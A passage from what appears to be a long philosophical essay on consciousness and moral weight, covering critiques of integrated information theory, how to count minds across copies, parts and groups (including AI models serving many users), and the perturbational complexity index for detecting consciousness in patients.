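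Tononi and Andrew Haun have since proposed that a grid experiences empty space. Any connected patch of a grid has causes and effects of its own, and these patches overlap in the same way as the regions we can pick out in our visual field. This offers an account of why space feels extended, but it is evidence that grids experience anything only if we already accept that a structure of this kind is an experience wherever it occurs.

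In *Integrated Information Theory*, Aaronson also accuses Tononi of a double standard for appealing to intuition about the cerebellum while telling Aaronson to ignore his own intuition about grids. The cerebellum has several times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex but doesn't seem to contribute to consciousness, and IIT's supporters explain this by its modular wiring, which should give it a low $\Phi$. People with severe damage to the cerebellum still report experiences, whereas we have no comparable evidence about grids. This justifies using the cerebellum as evidence, but only the theory itself supports the conclusion about grids.

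Barrett and colleagues give a milder reply: a system can have a high $\Phi$ without having much consciousness. A grid whose gates are all inactive would have an experience with very simple contents that never change, so they propose measuring an experience's variation and complexity as well as its average $\Phi$. They also claim that the grid would have one experience when someone first assembled it and no more until its state changed. IIT's formulas don't seem to imply this, because they assign a $\Phi$ to the present state whether or not the next state is different. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that IIT officially treats $\Phi$ as the quantity of consciousness, so their reply revises the theory.

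An inactive grid can have a high $\Phi$ because a unit contributes to $\Phi$ through what it could do. Albantakis and colleagues show this with a network of five units whose $\Phi$ is 22.26. Switching one unit off lowers $\Phi$ slightly, but disabling it so that it can't switch on lowers $\Phi$ to 3.35. Bishop thought it absurd that removing an unused part of a robot's program could change what the robot feels, but IIT's supporters accept the equivalent claim about neurons. The INTREPID consortium plans to test this claim by comparing inactive neurons with disabled ones.

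### The same behaviour without feedback

Albantakis and colleagues also describe three circuits that control a tollbooth. Each has three units, opens the gate after eight coins, and cycles through eight states as it counts. The circuits behave identically but are wired differently.

| Circuit | $\varphi_s$ | $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 21.01 |
| Second | 2 | 3.64 |
| Third | 0 | Splits into three systems with low values |

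In the third circuit, one unit sends signals to the other two but receives none from them, so the three don't form a whole.

In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues used the same kind of difference against IIT in their *unfolding argument*. If a network with feedback runs for a fixed number of steps, we can build a feedforward network that gives the same outputs by using a separate copy of the original for each step. For example, a single gate with feedback can track whether it has received an odd number of 1s. Without feedback, three gates in a row can do this for three inputs, with each gate combining the next input with the previous gate's result. Because no signal returns to an earlier gate, $\varphi_s$ is 0.

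If we could unfold a brain into a feedforward network, the network would give the same answer as the brain to every question, including whether it was in pain. Doerig and colleagues argue that experiments on consciousness ultimately rely on what subjects say and do. No such experiment could then show that the brain is conscious and the network isn't. They conclude that integrated information theory (IIT) is either false or outside science.

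An unfolded brain would be impractically large. With steps of a millisecond, an hour of activity would take 3.6 million copies. The size of the network doesn't affect the argument, which only requires that it is possible. But it does mean that every report we have relied on came from a brain with feedback. IIT's supporters can therefore test the theory on human brains, whose reports they have reason to trust, and then extrapolate to systems whose reports they don't trust. Naotsugu Tsuchiya and others replied along these lines in 2020, arguing that a science of consciousness can use the structure of experience as well as inputs and outputs.

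The unfolding argument may also apply too broadly, because functionalists also distinguish between systems that behave identically. In 2021, Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel generalised the argument to any theory whose predictions can change while a subject's reports stay the same, so anyone who rejects IIT for this reason should have doubts about functionalism as well. The argument still counts against using IIT on unfamiliar systems, because it shows that nothing such a system says or does could correct a mistaken value of $\Phi$.

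In *Dissociating artificial intelligence from artificial consciousness* (2024), Graham Findlay, Tononi and others analyse a very simple computer that perfectly simulates another small system. They find that the two have different cause–effect structures, whatever function the computer simulates. They conclude that a computer could reproduce a person's behaviour, possibly by simulating every neuron, without having that person's experience.

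Under IIT, then, a machine's physical connections matter, and its program matters only through the states it puts the machine in. Campero and colleagues therefore classify IIT's challenge to digital consciousness as one about physical organisation. They also note that one can deny that computation makes a system conscious and still think that digital systems with suitable hardware could be conscious. A chip whose physical connections resembled those of a brain might have a high $\Phi$. Leuenberger discounted emulations because he thought their states were harder to decode. An easily decoded emulation would therefore count for more in his view, but easier decoding would make no difference under IIT.

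### Why Φ is undefined for a brain

Before we can calculate $\varphi_s$ for a brain, we have to decide what its units are, which states they can be in and how long each time step lasts. The units could be neurons, groups of neurons or molecules. Under IIT, the right choice, or *graining*, is the one that gives the highest value. But in 2019, Adam Barrett and Pedro Mediano showed that the calculation has no definite answer for many grainings, because it requires the probability of the next state given only the present one.

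Suppose a clock hand moves through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 and then starts again. If we call the first two positions "early" and the last two "late", the clock is early for two steps, then late for two steps. When the clock is early, its next state is early if the hand has just arrived at 0, and late if the clock was already early one step ago, so the present state alone doesn't give us a probability for the next one.

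We could assume that every possible history is equally likely, which would make the probability 1/2 here. Barrett and Mediano considered this solution but found that the results don't always settle on a stable value as we take more of the past into account. For example, they don't settle for a random walk, in which each step starts from where the last one ended.

In version 4.0 of integrated information theory, Albantakis and colleagues assume that a system has finitely many states, changes in discrete steps and has a complete table of transition probabilities. They also outline how to search through coarser grainings, but this requires a table for each one. Barrett and colleagues conclude that $\Phi$ is still undefined for brains because, under the usual grainings, a brain's next state depends on earlier states as well as the current one. They add that nobody has computed $\Phi$ for any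 real physical system.

The formulas are also hard to apply to continuous quantities. They treat all states as equally likely, but a uniform distribution over a neuron's voltages exists only if the voltage has exact upper and lower limits. Barrett and colleagues suggest rewriting the theory to use only a system's present state, perhaps the state of its electromagnetic field. They admit this would be a major change, because all the current formulas compare a state with its possible causes and effects.

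A cellular automaton avoids these problems as long as we treat its cells as the units, because its next state depends only on the present one. But the theory also requires us to consider groups of cells, and then the problem with memory can return.

Even a formula that worked for every system might not be the right one. Barrett and colleagues point out that someone would still have to prove that no other formula fits the axioms. The axioms leave room for different calculations. In the example with three units, A alone had a $\varphi_s$ of 0.06 in the preprint by Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022). The published version has the same axioms, apart from small differences in wording, but it treats the background differently when calculating causes, and the value became 0.04.

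### The 2025 adversarial collaboration

In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a large test of IIT and *global workspace theory* in *Nature*. According to global workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain playing a central role. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what each one predicted.

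The 256 participants looked at clearly visible images, such as faces, objects and letters, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers measured brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging, magnetoencephalography (which detects the brain's magnetic fields) or electrodes inside the skull.

| Question | Prediction from IIT | Prediction from workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
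| Which areas contain information about the image? | Mainly the back of the cortex | The prefrontal cortex as well | Both, but some features were hard to find in the prefrontal cortex |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image | A burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | Lasting activity at the back, and generally no burst at the end |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The front and the sensory areas, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back, but some between the front and early visual areas |

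The results therefore went against important predictions of both theories. The missing synchrony was the main problem for IIT, because its supporters hold that connections among these areas make the experience possible.

None of this is much evidence for or against $\Phi$. Barrett and colleagues note that the experiments tested only some of the intuitions behind IIT and did not measure integrated information, even indirectly. The prediction about the back of the cortex relies on a judgement that this region's dense, grid-like wiring probably gives it a high $\Phi$. The prediction could therefore fail because the judgement is wrong, even if the formula is right, or succeed because the region matters for some reason unrelated to $\Phi$. Even the perturbational complexity index, a clinical measure that IIT inspired, is only a proxy for $\Phi$, and nobody can put a limit on how far the two might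 differ.

### Φ as a moral weight

If $\Phi$ measures the quantity of consciousness, one might use it as a moral weight. But it can't measure the welfare being weighted. It is a sum of terms that are never negative, so a minute of agony and a minute of delight could have the same value. Albantakis and colleagues leave emotion out of the axioms because they think an experience can lack it.

According to IIT, whatever makes pain feel bad must be in the pattern of causes, effects and overlaps that $\Phi$ adds up. So far, the theory's supporters have proposed such patterns for the experience of space and the flow of time. Barrett and colleagues find it hard to see how the theory could capture the capacity for suffering. Until someone identifies a pattern for pain, we need a separate source of values, as in Tomasik's formula.

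$\Phi$ is also questionable as a multiplier. Suppose someone with a toothache walks from a dark room into a crowded street, and the sights and sounds double the $\Phi$ of their experience. If the toothache itself feels the same, it hasn't become twice as bad. We could instead add up only the part of the pattern that makes up the toothache. Albantakis and colleagues define such parts, but nobody knows which part makes up a toothache.

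The wide range of possible $\Phi$ values makes the problem worse. In a system of $n$ units, at most $2^n - 1$ subsets have their own causes and effects, and at most $2^{2^n - 1} - 1$ relations can hold among them. The limit on relations is about $9 \times 10^{18}$ for six units and about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ for seven. Real systems may stay far below these limits, but if $\Phi$ grew at a similar rate, a slightly larger brain could outweigh a vast number of smaller ones. Taking the logarithm of $\Phi$ would make the differences much smaller. The six-unit network with varied connections has about 1,500 times the $\Phi$ of the ring, but the base-2 logarithm of its $\Phi$ is only 4.6 times the ring's. IIT does not specify whether moral weight should follow $\Phi$ or its logarithm.

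Barrett and colleagues suggest measuring how much an experience varies. This might help to describe a state of consciousness, but it would be a bad way to weight suffering, because a constant pain would count for less than one that came and went.

The grid may be less of a problem for ethics than for the theory of consciousness. If an experience of empty space is neither good nor bad, its welfare is zero, and multiplying it by an enormous $\Phi$ still gives zero. But if empty space feels even slightly pleasant, a large enough grid would matter more than all of humanity.

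## Copies, parts and groups: how many minds to count

A moral weight applies to one mind, so we can't add up welfare until we know how many minds there are. Suppose a person has a pain worth −10, and a computer runs a digital mind with a pain worth −6. A backup computer runs the same mind in step with the first. If the backup adds a second mind, the digital pain totals −12 and is more urgent than the person's. If it doesn't, the total is −6 and the person's pain is more urgent. Each mind has the same weight in both cases, so only the count changes the result. IIT's exclusion rule settles some of these questions by counting only one system as a mind wherever several overlap, but the other criteria mostly don't specify how to count.

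### Running the same mind twice

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considers two brains that match down to the last atom. On the view he calls *Duplication*, they have two experiences that feel exactly alike. On *Unification*, there is only one experience, and it has a spare brain. (This isn't a question about personal identity, since one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once.)

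Under Unification, copying a brain in agony would be harmless. Unification would also imply that nobody could cause or prevent any pain in an infinite universe, because chance would produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do, and so every possible pain would already exist. Bostrom takes this as a reason to accept Duplication. On a mailing list, a contributor named Bruno called the argument "wishful thinking". That complaint is fair if the number of experiences is simply a fact, because facts can be unwelcome. But Bostrom suggests that the meaning of the question depends partly on what its answers imply for ethics and evidence.

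His argument from evidence is harder to dismiss. Suppose the background radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 K. In an infinite universe, some observers will wrongly measure 3.1 K, but far more will measure 2.7 K, so our reading of 2.7 K is evidence of the true temperature. Under Unification, each distinct experience occurs exactly once, however many brains have it. Readings of 3.1 K are then as common as readings of 2.7 K, so ours is no longer evidence of the true temperature. The measurements that suggest the universe is infinite would be worthless for the same reason.

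Bostrom found only one defender of Unification in print, the philosopher Zuboff, who imagines two identical brains with identical inputs at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap matching pieces until all the matter has changed ends. Zuboff argues that no single swap seems to move you across the table, yet you finish on the other side, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there were two matching streams of experience throughout, whether we say the brains changed places or exchanged their matter.

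UDASSA falls between the two views. Both brains yield the same string, which appears only once in the sum, but the second brain provides a second program that outputs the string, roughly doubling its weight. By contrast, if we measure how many bits a system saves in describing a computation, two laptops running the same program score no higher than one, because the second laptop saves no more bits.

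### Fractions of a mind

If two computers hold two minds, we can ask when the second mind appears. Bostrom assumes that a suitable program would have experiences, and he turns one computer into two in four steps:

1. Current flows along a copper wire as the program runs.
2. We imagine a plane down the middle of the wire. No current happens to cross it.
3. We slide a sheet of insulation into the plane.
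4. We cut through the insulation and move the halves far apart.

Suppose a computer has one mind. We divide every wire, memory register and logic gate by imagining a plane through it, insulating the two halves from each other along that plane, and then moving them apart. If this produces two minds, the second must appear with the insulation, because imagining a plane can't create a mind and the last step only moves parts that already work independently. Before the insulation was added, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would have gone around it through the lower half. Afterwards, each half would respond to its own inputs. The number of minds therefore depends on what would happen under other conditions, even though the insulation changes nothing in the actual run. Anyone who shares Bishop's doubts about counterfactual robustness should also doubt that the number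 of minds can depend on such conditions.

The separation can be gradual in two ways. One is to insulate the components one at a time. A single doubled gate is too simple to have its own experience, but once the insulated section is large enough and stays separate for long enough, part of the experience occurs twice, perhaps the sound of a violin but not the sight of the room. *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?*, an essay on the Reducing Suffering website, counts this as about 1.5 minds but notes that Bostrom may not. He probably doesn't, because fully duplicating half of an experience is different from creating half a duplicate of the whole experience.

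The other way is to use insulation that leaks at random, which leads to real fractions of an experience. The same problem arises in one computer with unreliable gates. Suppose each gate gives the right output 99% of the time and the program needs 1,000 operations. About one run in 23,000 will be free of errors by luck. Bostrom distinguishes three versions of this lucky run. If each gate is reliable unless a separate chance device disables it, and no device does so during the run, the computer carries out the program. If some devices do disable their gates, and those gates give the right outputs by accident, the computer only mimics the program. If the gates are inherently 99% reliable, the answer seems to lie in between. We could gradually lower their reliability until their outputs were pure noise, and no step looks like the one where a whole experience would vanish. Bostrom concludes that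 the quantity of experience falls smoothly, so a system might have 0.85 of a mind.

A pain in 0.85 of a mind feels no milder than the same pain in a whole mind. There is less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do. This weakens an argument Chalmers gives for functionalism, in which surgeons replace a man's neurons one by one with chips that do the same job. If his experience of bright red faded to a dull pink, he would still believe he saw bright red and so be badly wrong about his own mind. Chalmers infers that the experience wouldn't fade. But the quantity of experience could shrink to nothing without the red ever looking duller to him.

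Bostrom gives no formula for the fraction, and a moral criterion would need one. The lucky computer has 0.98 of a mind if the fraction is the reliability of a single gate, on a scale where a coin toss scores 0, but about 0.00004 if it is the probability that the whole run goes right. The computer's pain has over 20,000 times as much weight on the first measure as on the second.

### Wires two atoms thick

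Suppose a computer with wires two atoms thick runs a mind, and we could split it into two computers with wires one atom thick. If the original computer holds one mind, the split creates a second mind without changing any step of the computation. If it already holds two, we can double a person's moral weight by doubling the thickness of the wires.

Almond accepts a version of the second answer. According to *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?*, he thinks more redundancy in the material gives a mind more value, other things being equal. *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, also on Reducing Suffering, argues that thickness shouldn't matter because the mind couldn't detect it. It adds that there is no law of conservation of consciousness, so a second mind can appear when the halves separate. It concedes that the detection argument has a weakness, because asking what "you" could detect already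 assumes how many of you there are.

The table gives the results under several criteria, counting a computer with thin wires as 1.

| Criterion | Thick wires | After insulating the halves |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's counterfactual test | 1 | 2 |
| Average over interpretations, weighted by simplicity | About 1 | 1 or 2 |
| UDASSA, locating the mind by coordinates | 2 | 2 |
| UDASSA, following the computer from its origin | 1 | 1 |
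| Φ, with whole gates as units | 1 | 2 |

The average barely changes with thickness because each interpretation of one layer, good or contrived, has a counterpart on the other. The relative weights of good and contrived interpretations therefore stay the same. After the split, the total depends on whether we treat the halves as one physical system or two, which Tomasik's formula does not specify.

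Under UDASSA, suppose a program that locates one layer by its coordinates is 6,300 bits long. A program for the other layer has the same length, so together they contribute $2 \cdot 2^{-6300} = 2^{-6299}$, twice as much as a thin computer. But a program could instead locate the computer at its construction and follow it from there. It wouldn't need to pick a layer, so thickness would make no difference. After a split, it would need an extra bit to pick a half, so each half would get half the weight. Two thin computers built separately would have no shared history, and together could get twice the weight of one. The number of minds in a pair of identical machines would then depend on how they were made.

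For Φ, we can use the two gates that copy each other, which have a Φ of 4. Thicker gates have the same table of transitions, so they also have a Φ of 4. Insulating the halves leaves two separate pairs with a Φ of 4 each. The four half-gates don't form a larger whole, because a cut between the pairs loses nothing. (If we took half-gates as the units from the start, we would have to calculate Φ for the thick pair again.)

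If adding insulation suddenly increases the number of minds, removing it reduces the number. Someone could then wire together a thousand synchronised copies of a mind in agony and claim to have removed 99.9% of the suffering, though no copy would feel any relief. That is hard to accept, but it seems better than counting minds by the thickness of their wires. Extra copper gives a mind nothing it could use, whereas insulation produces two systems that could go on to have different lives.

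### A brain minus one neuron

Minds can also overlap. If we removed one neuron from a human brain, the rest would still be a mind. The rest has nearly the same structure before the neuron is removed, so most criteria should count it as a mind then too. A brain with 86 billion neurons contains 86 billion parts that each lack one neuron and about $3.7 \times 10^{21}$ that each lack two.

We can't correct for this by dividing every total by the same number. A human brain has about 390 times as many neurons as a chicken's, which has about 220 million. It therefore contains about 390 times as many parts that lack one neuron, but about 150,000 times as many that lack two. So the weight of a person relative to a chicken depends on how many neurons a part can lack and still be counted.

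In *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, Cutter uses the problem to argue that physicalism is false. There is exactly one conscious being where you are, he argues, but if physicalism is true, there are many, including one made up of all of your brain except one neuron. A physicalist can reply that these beings are hardly distinct, just as drawing the edge of a cloud in many slightly different places doesn't give us many clouds.

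Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, accepts that minds can contain other minds. His clearest example comes from Block, who imagined the people of China using two-way radios to carry out the functional organisation of one person's mind for an hour. The citizens don't lose consciousness while they do this, so a functionalist should find both a billion small minds and a large one. It is less clear whether China minus one citizen is yet another mind. Tomasik considers several rules for counting:

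- Counting only the smallest minds leaves out the collective one, and the smallest might be neurons or atoms.
- Counting only the largest leaves out the citizens, and the largest might be the whole multiverse.
- Counting every subset of the universe includes half of your brain together with half of a stranger's. With $10^{80}$ atoms, there are about $2^{10^{80}}$ subsets.
- Counting only connected regions still includes your body plus a cubic centimetre of air in front of your forehead.
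- Counting the smallest systems that match a template for some kind of experience excludes the air.

The template rule looks best, but it doesn't always pick out a single system. If a pattern needs any 99 of 100 neurons, 100 different systems tie as the smallest that match it. Tomasik finds none of the proposals satisfactory. For now, he picks out the most obvious individuals at each obvious level of organisation and weights them by how sentient they seem.

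The exclusion rule would give a single answer for China, but it would also let minds appear or vanish suddenly. *Mind is uncountable*, a forum post, notes that IIT's creators explicitly accept this. The post suggests describing experiences by a graph of the links that bind them. We would then measure an amount of experience instead of looking for a whole number of minds.

Bostrom's test for copies, whether they can process different inputs at the same time, could also help here. A brain and the same brain minus one neuron can't do this, any more than the two layers of a thick wire can, so they should count as one mind. In the China brain thought experiment, a citizen can daydream between radio messages without changing the collective's thoughts, which is some reason to count the citizen and the collective separately. This independence comes in degrees, so the test would probably give a fractional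 number of minds for the two halves of an ordinary brain.

### Conscious subsystems

Much smaller parts of a brain raise a different problem, because they might be conscious without having much in common with the whole. Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, examine the hypothesis that brains have experiences which the person who talks to us can't access. They did this work for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of helping people and animals. The argument they consider has two premises:

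1. Some neural subsystems would be conscious if they operated in isolation.
2. Whatever would be conscious in isolation is also conscious as part of a larger conscious system.

Even a small chance that both are true can have a large effect. Suppose there is one conscious subsystem for every 220 million neurons, which gives a human about 400 and a chicken one. If each premise has a probability of 0.2, the expected number of subjects in a human brain is

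$$0.2 \cdot 0.2 \cdot 400 + (1 - 0.04) \cdot 1 \approx 17$$

A human brain could hold 8.6 million subsystems of 10,000 neurons each, about as many neurons as some insects have. If each premise, and the claim that the brain divides up this way, has a probability of only 0.05, the expected number is still about 1,076.

Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, argues that typical brains host many minds if minds depend only on the intrinsic physical properties of things like brains. A hemispherectomy removes or disconnects one half of the brain. If the patient stays conscious with the other half, this supports the premise that a very large part of a brain can have a mind on its own. It leaves open whether that half was already a mind before the operation, because it was then exchanging signals with the other half, so its activity wasn't what it would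 have been alone.

Fischer and colleagues give both premises low probabilities, and their best argument concerns the first. For a functionalist, having enough neurons doesn't make a system conscious unless they are organised in the right way. A human brain has over 400,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, but each part of it evolved to contribute to a person rather than to control a whole animal, as a fly's brain does. Extra neurons can sharpen our senses without duplicating everything that conscious pain requires. This argument is convincing for parts the size of a fly's brain, but not for a brain minus one neuron, which is organised almost exactly like the whole.

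Fischer and colleagues also warn against generalising from theories that only identify what accompanies consciousness in people. Even if a certain kind of feedback accompanies reports of experience in humans, we can't conclude that it produces experience in every system that has it.

Even if a brain contains subsystems, they may not all suffer when the whole brain does. *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?* gives the example of a human brain made up of a million insect-sized parts, of which 100,000 are suffering at any ordinary moment. If a punch in the face raises this to 200,000, it adds 100,000 suffering parts. Multiplying the person's pain by a million would overstate the harm tenfold.

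The hypothesis also wouldn't clearly favour people over animals. Fischer and colleagues cite estimates that campaigns to improve the lives of farmed chickens do at least 5,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities, if a chicken's welfare counts as much as a human's. A factor of 400 in favour of humans wouldn't reverse that. Theories that allow for conscious subsystems also make it more likely that mites and ants are conscious, and there are about 20 quadrillion ants. Fischer and colleagues recommend not acting on the hypothesis for now, partly because we can't ask a subsystem how it feels, and partly because someone could just as easily invent a theory on which small brains feel more.

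### Is the United States conscious?

Instead of looking for minds inside a person, we can look for a mind that has people as its parts. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, reasons in steps that a materialist should find hard to refuse:

1. Rabbits are conscious, since they are biologically a lot like us.
2. Aliens who behaved very much as we do would be conscious even if their bodies worked differently. To deny this would be chauvinism about life on Earth.
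3. Some of these aliens could be spread out in space, such as a swarm of small bodies that think together by radio. So a group can be conscious.
4. Since a rabbit is conscious, a group needn't be very clever to qualify.
5. The United States is a group of this kind.

The last step depends on what the country does. Part of the evidence in Schwitzgebel (2012), *New Paper in Draft*, is that the country responds to its environment in sophisticated ways, has internal representations that no outside user assigned to it, and reports on and criticises itself. He leaves open whether to accept the conclusion, give up materialism, look for a good reason to keep materialism without the conclusion, or distrust this style of metaphysics.

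Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, proposes a principle that limits when conscious beings can make up a larger one. The principle is more selective than a complete ban on nested minds, which would be too strong. If scientists discovered that a single neuron in your brain had a faint experience, a complete ban would imply that you had none. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, raises three concerns about Kammerer's principle: it may not exclude all real groups, it makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members, and it seems ad hoc.

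The second concern may be less serious than it looks, because those details can affect how strong the evidence is. When a spokesperson says that the country regrets a war, we can explain the sentence by what the spokesperson and a few officials think. No single body in the swarm could have composed the sentence, so only the organisation of the whole explains it. The country's self-reports are therefore much weaker evidence than the swarm's, though this doesn't prove that the United States has no mind.

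Schwitzgebel claims that the United States meets all plausible materialist criteria for consciousness. IIT may be an exception, since it would exclude the country if its citizens had higher values of $\varphi_s$ than it does. Someone who thinks IIT's exclusion rule is ad hoc won't find this exception persuasive.

Group minds are a problem for a utilitarian because there could be so many of them. One national mind with the weight of one person would hardly matter beside hundreds of millions of citizens, but Tomasik asks whether each state, street and household would be conscious too, and whether a corporate merger reduces the number of minds. A city of a million people contains about 500 billion pairs. If even one pair in 100,000 had a mind, there would be more of these minds than people.

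### One model, many users

Computers that serve many people at once combine these problems. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) describes one AI model on one cluster of processors that provides conversations for 100 virtual friends. To separate the things we might count, suppose a company trains one model and runs it on two clusters, with five copies running on each. Together the copies provide 100 virtual friends, and each friend has had three conversations with its user.

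| What we count | Number | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | Unrelated conversations count as one mind |
| Hardware (clusters) | 2 | Moving the same work to other machines changes the count |
| Instance (running copy) | 10 | One copy may serve many friends, and a friend may move between copies |
| Virtual friend | 100 | Friends may differ only in name |
| Conversation | 300 | A friend that remembers its user counts three times |

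Shiller counts digital minds by the interfaces that users see, such as virtual friends, each of which has a particular social or economic role and a fairly coherent perspective as an agent. On this basis, he thinks there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though his uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

Shiller defines digital minds by how they appear, so these estimates don't measure how many systems feel anything. He uses five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. For some purposes he also scores each trait from 1 to 3, squares the total and divides by 225. A total of 10 gives 0.44 and a total of 7 gives 0.22, so the first system is about twice as "minded" as the second. The lowest possible total, 5, gives 1/9, so nine systems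 that barely show any of the traits would count as much as one that fully shows them all. That may be acceptable in a forecast, but it would be a poor rule for moral weight.

Bostrom's test suggests counting each conversation as a possible subject of experience, or each friend where memory links the conversations, because changing what one user types needn't affect the replies to another, even if both use the same chips. Under this test, the count also depends on whether the computer reuses its results. If a hundred users send the same message and the computer works out the same reply a hundred times, Duplication implies a hundred runs of whatever experience the work involves. If the computer works out the reply once and sends the stored copy to everyone, there is only one run, and the users can't tell the difference. Under IIT, we would ignore the conversations and look for conscious systems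 among the physical parts of the processors.

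## How the criteria judge people, animals and ordinary machines

Once we know how many minds to count, we can compare the weight a criterion gives each of them with what people already believe. Those beliefs are firm for healthy adults and rocks but not for insects and software. After surveying the evidence, Muehlhauser concluded that mammals, birds and fishes are more likely than not to be conscious and that insects are unlikely to be. But he calls his probabilities "made-up" and difficult to justify, so a criterion gains little support from agreeing with him about bees.

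A criterion that ranked rocks above adults would be in serious trouble. Ranking them correctly shows much less, because criteria that disagree about almost everything else can do it too. Suppose a being with $N$ neurons has the weight

$$w = \left(\frac{N}{86\ \text{billion}}\right)^{a}$$

For any positive $a$, a human has a weight of 1 and a rock has a weight of 0, so to choose $a$ we need a judgement about something in between, such as a chicken. A chicken has 220 million neurons, which gives it a weight of 0.0026 if $a$ is 1, 0.05 if $a$ is 1/2, and 0.55 if $a$ is 1/10. If people say that a chicken matters about a twentieth as much as a person, $a$ must be about 1/2, and that one opinion also determines the weights of mice, trout and bees.

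### Fitting a criterion to the firm cases

On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik proposes training a classifier on familiar experiences and relying on it for unfamiliar ones. He points out that if we label the examples by intuition and the classifier recognises only exact matches, it just returns our own opinions. A classifier that accepts looser matches can help us judge systems we haven't considered, but it also extends any biases in our labels to those systems.

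Adam Shriver gives an example of such a bias in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, a report for Rethink Priorities. People might find chimpanzees cuter than pigs, pigs cuter than chickens and chickens cuter than shrimp, which is also roughly how many people would rank the animals' moral weights. A classifier trained on our sympathies could therefore learn to measure cuteness, and we wouldn't notice if we tested it only on the same animals.

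One precaution is to test a criterion on cases where the bias and the property we care about would lead to different judgments, such as an ugly animal with a complex brain. Another is to use labels that don't depend on sympathy, such as people's reports of their own experience. People pass between waking, dreaming, deep sleep and anaesthesia, and can often say afterwards whether they experienced anything. Medical researchers have used these reports to calibrate a measure of consciousness, which they then apply to patients who can't report anything.

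### The perturbational complexity index

Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced the perturbational complexity index (PCI). Tononi was one of the authors, and the index borrows an idea from integrated information theory. If an experience is both unified and specific, a conscious brain should respond to a disturbance in a way that is both widespread and varied. The researchers calculate the index in four steps:

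1. They send a magnetic pulse through the skull to activate a patch of cortex, repeat this many times, and record the average electrical response with electrodes on the scalp.
2. They estimate where in the cortex the response came from. For each place and moment in the first 300 milliseconds, they write 1 if there was significant activity and 0 if there wasn't.
3. They measure how far the resulting table of 0s and 1s can be compressed, using the Lempel–Ziv method, which looks for patterns that have already occurred.
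4. They adjust the result for the proportion of 1s in the table.

Lempel–Ziv complexity is a computable measure related to Kolmogorov complexity. Pure noise is also hard to compress, but averaging over many pulses and keeping only significant activity removes most of the noise.

One volunteer's results show why a high PCI requires a response that is both widespread and varied. When the volunteer was awake, the pulse activated a series of areas at different times, and the PCI was 0.51. In deep sleep, the same pulse produced a brief local response and a PCI of 0.21. A stronger pulse activated much of the sleeping cortex, but the areas all behaved alike, so the table was easy to compress and the PCI was only 0.23.

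| Condition | People | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake and healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Deep sleep or general anaesthesia | 24 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Light sedation with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Dreaming | 1 | 0.46 |
| Vegetative state (awake, but showing only reflexes) | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state (small, inconsistent signs of awareness) | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Recovered from a minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
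| Locked-in (aware, but able to move only the eyes) | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

A larger study, *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016), used a benchmark of 150 healthy and brain-injured people who could say whether they had been conscious. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones without error. The conscious conditions included dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia, in which people have experiences but are disconnected from their surroundings.

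The researchers chose the cut-off to fit these 150 people, so patients outside the benchmark provide a better test than the perfect score does. Of 38 minimally conscious patients, 36 scored above the cut-off. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) reports that 11 of 12 such patients in Moscow exceeded the same cut-off, bringing the total across the two studies to 47 of 50.

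Nobody knows which patients in a vegetative state are conscious, so the index's hit rate for them can't be calculated. In the 2016 study, 9 of 43 scored above the cut-off, 21 scored below, and 13 had no measurable response. In Moscow, 4 of 11 scored above it. Sinitsyn and colleagues had six-month outcomes for three of these four. One had become minimally conscious, and two hadn't improved. The index may still have been right about those two, because a person can be conscious without recovering. A low score doesn't rule out consciousness, because a pulse aimed at damaged tissue can fail to produce a response.

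The index is also benchmarked against people's reports, which can be wrong. If someone had an experience under anaesthesia but forgot it before waking, they would report none, and their brain would be mislabelled as unconscious.

PCI can detect consciousness, but it doesn't measure how much a conscious experience matters. Casali and colleagues claim that it tracks graded levels of consciousness, and their lightly sedated volunteers averaged 0.39, compared with 0.55 for people who were awake. This doesn't imply that a burn would matter 71% as much under light sedation, because the sedative might dull the pain by more than 29%, or hardly at all. The index measures the brain's response to a magnetic pulse, so it doesn't show whether the person is in agony or pleasantly warm.

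Extending the index to other kinds of mind would also be hard. The cut-off applies to the human cortex, and applying it to an injured human brain is a short extrapolation from healthy ones. We could disturb a bee's brain or a computer and compress the response, but we couldn't use reports from bees or computers to set the cut-off.

### Neuron counts

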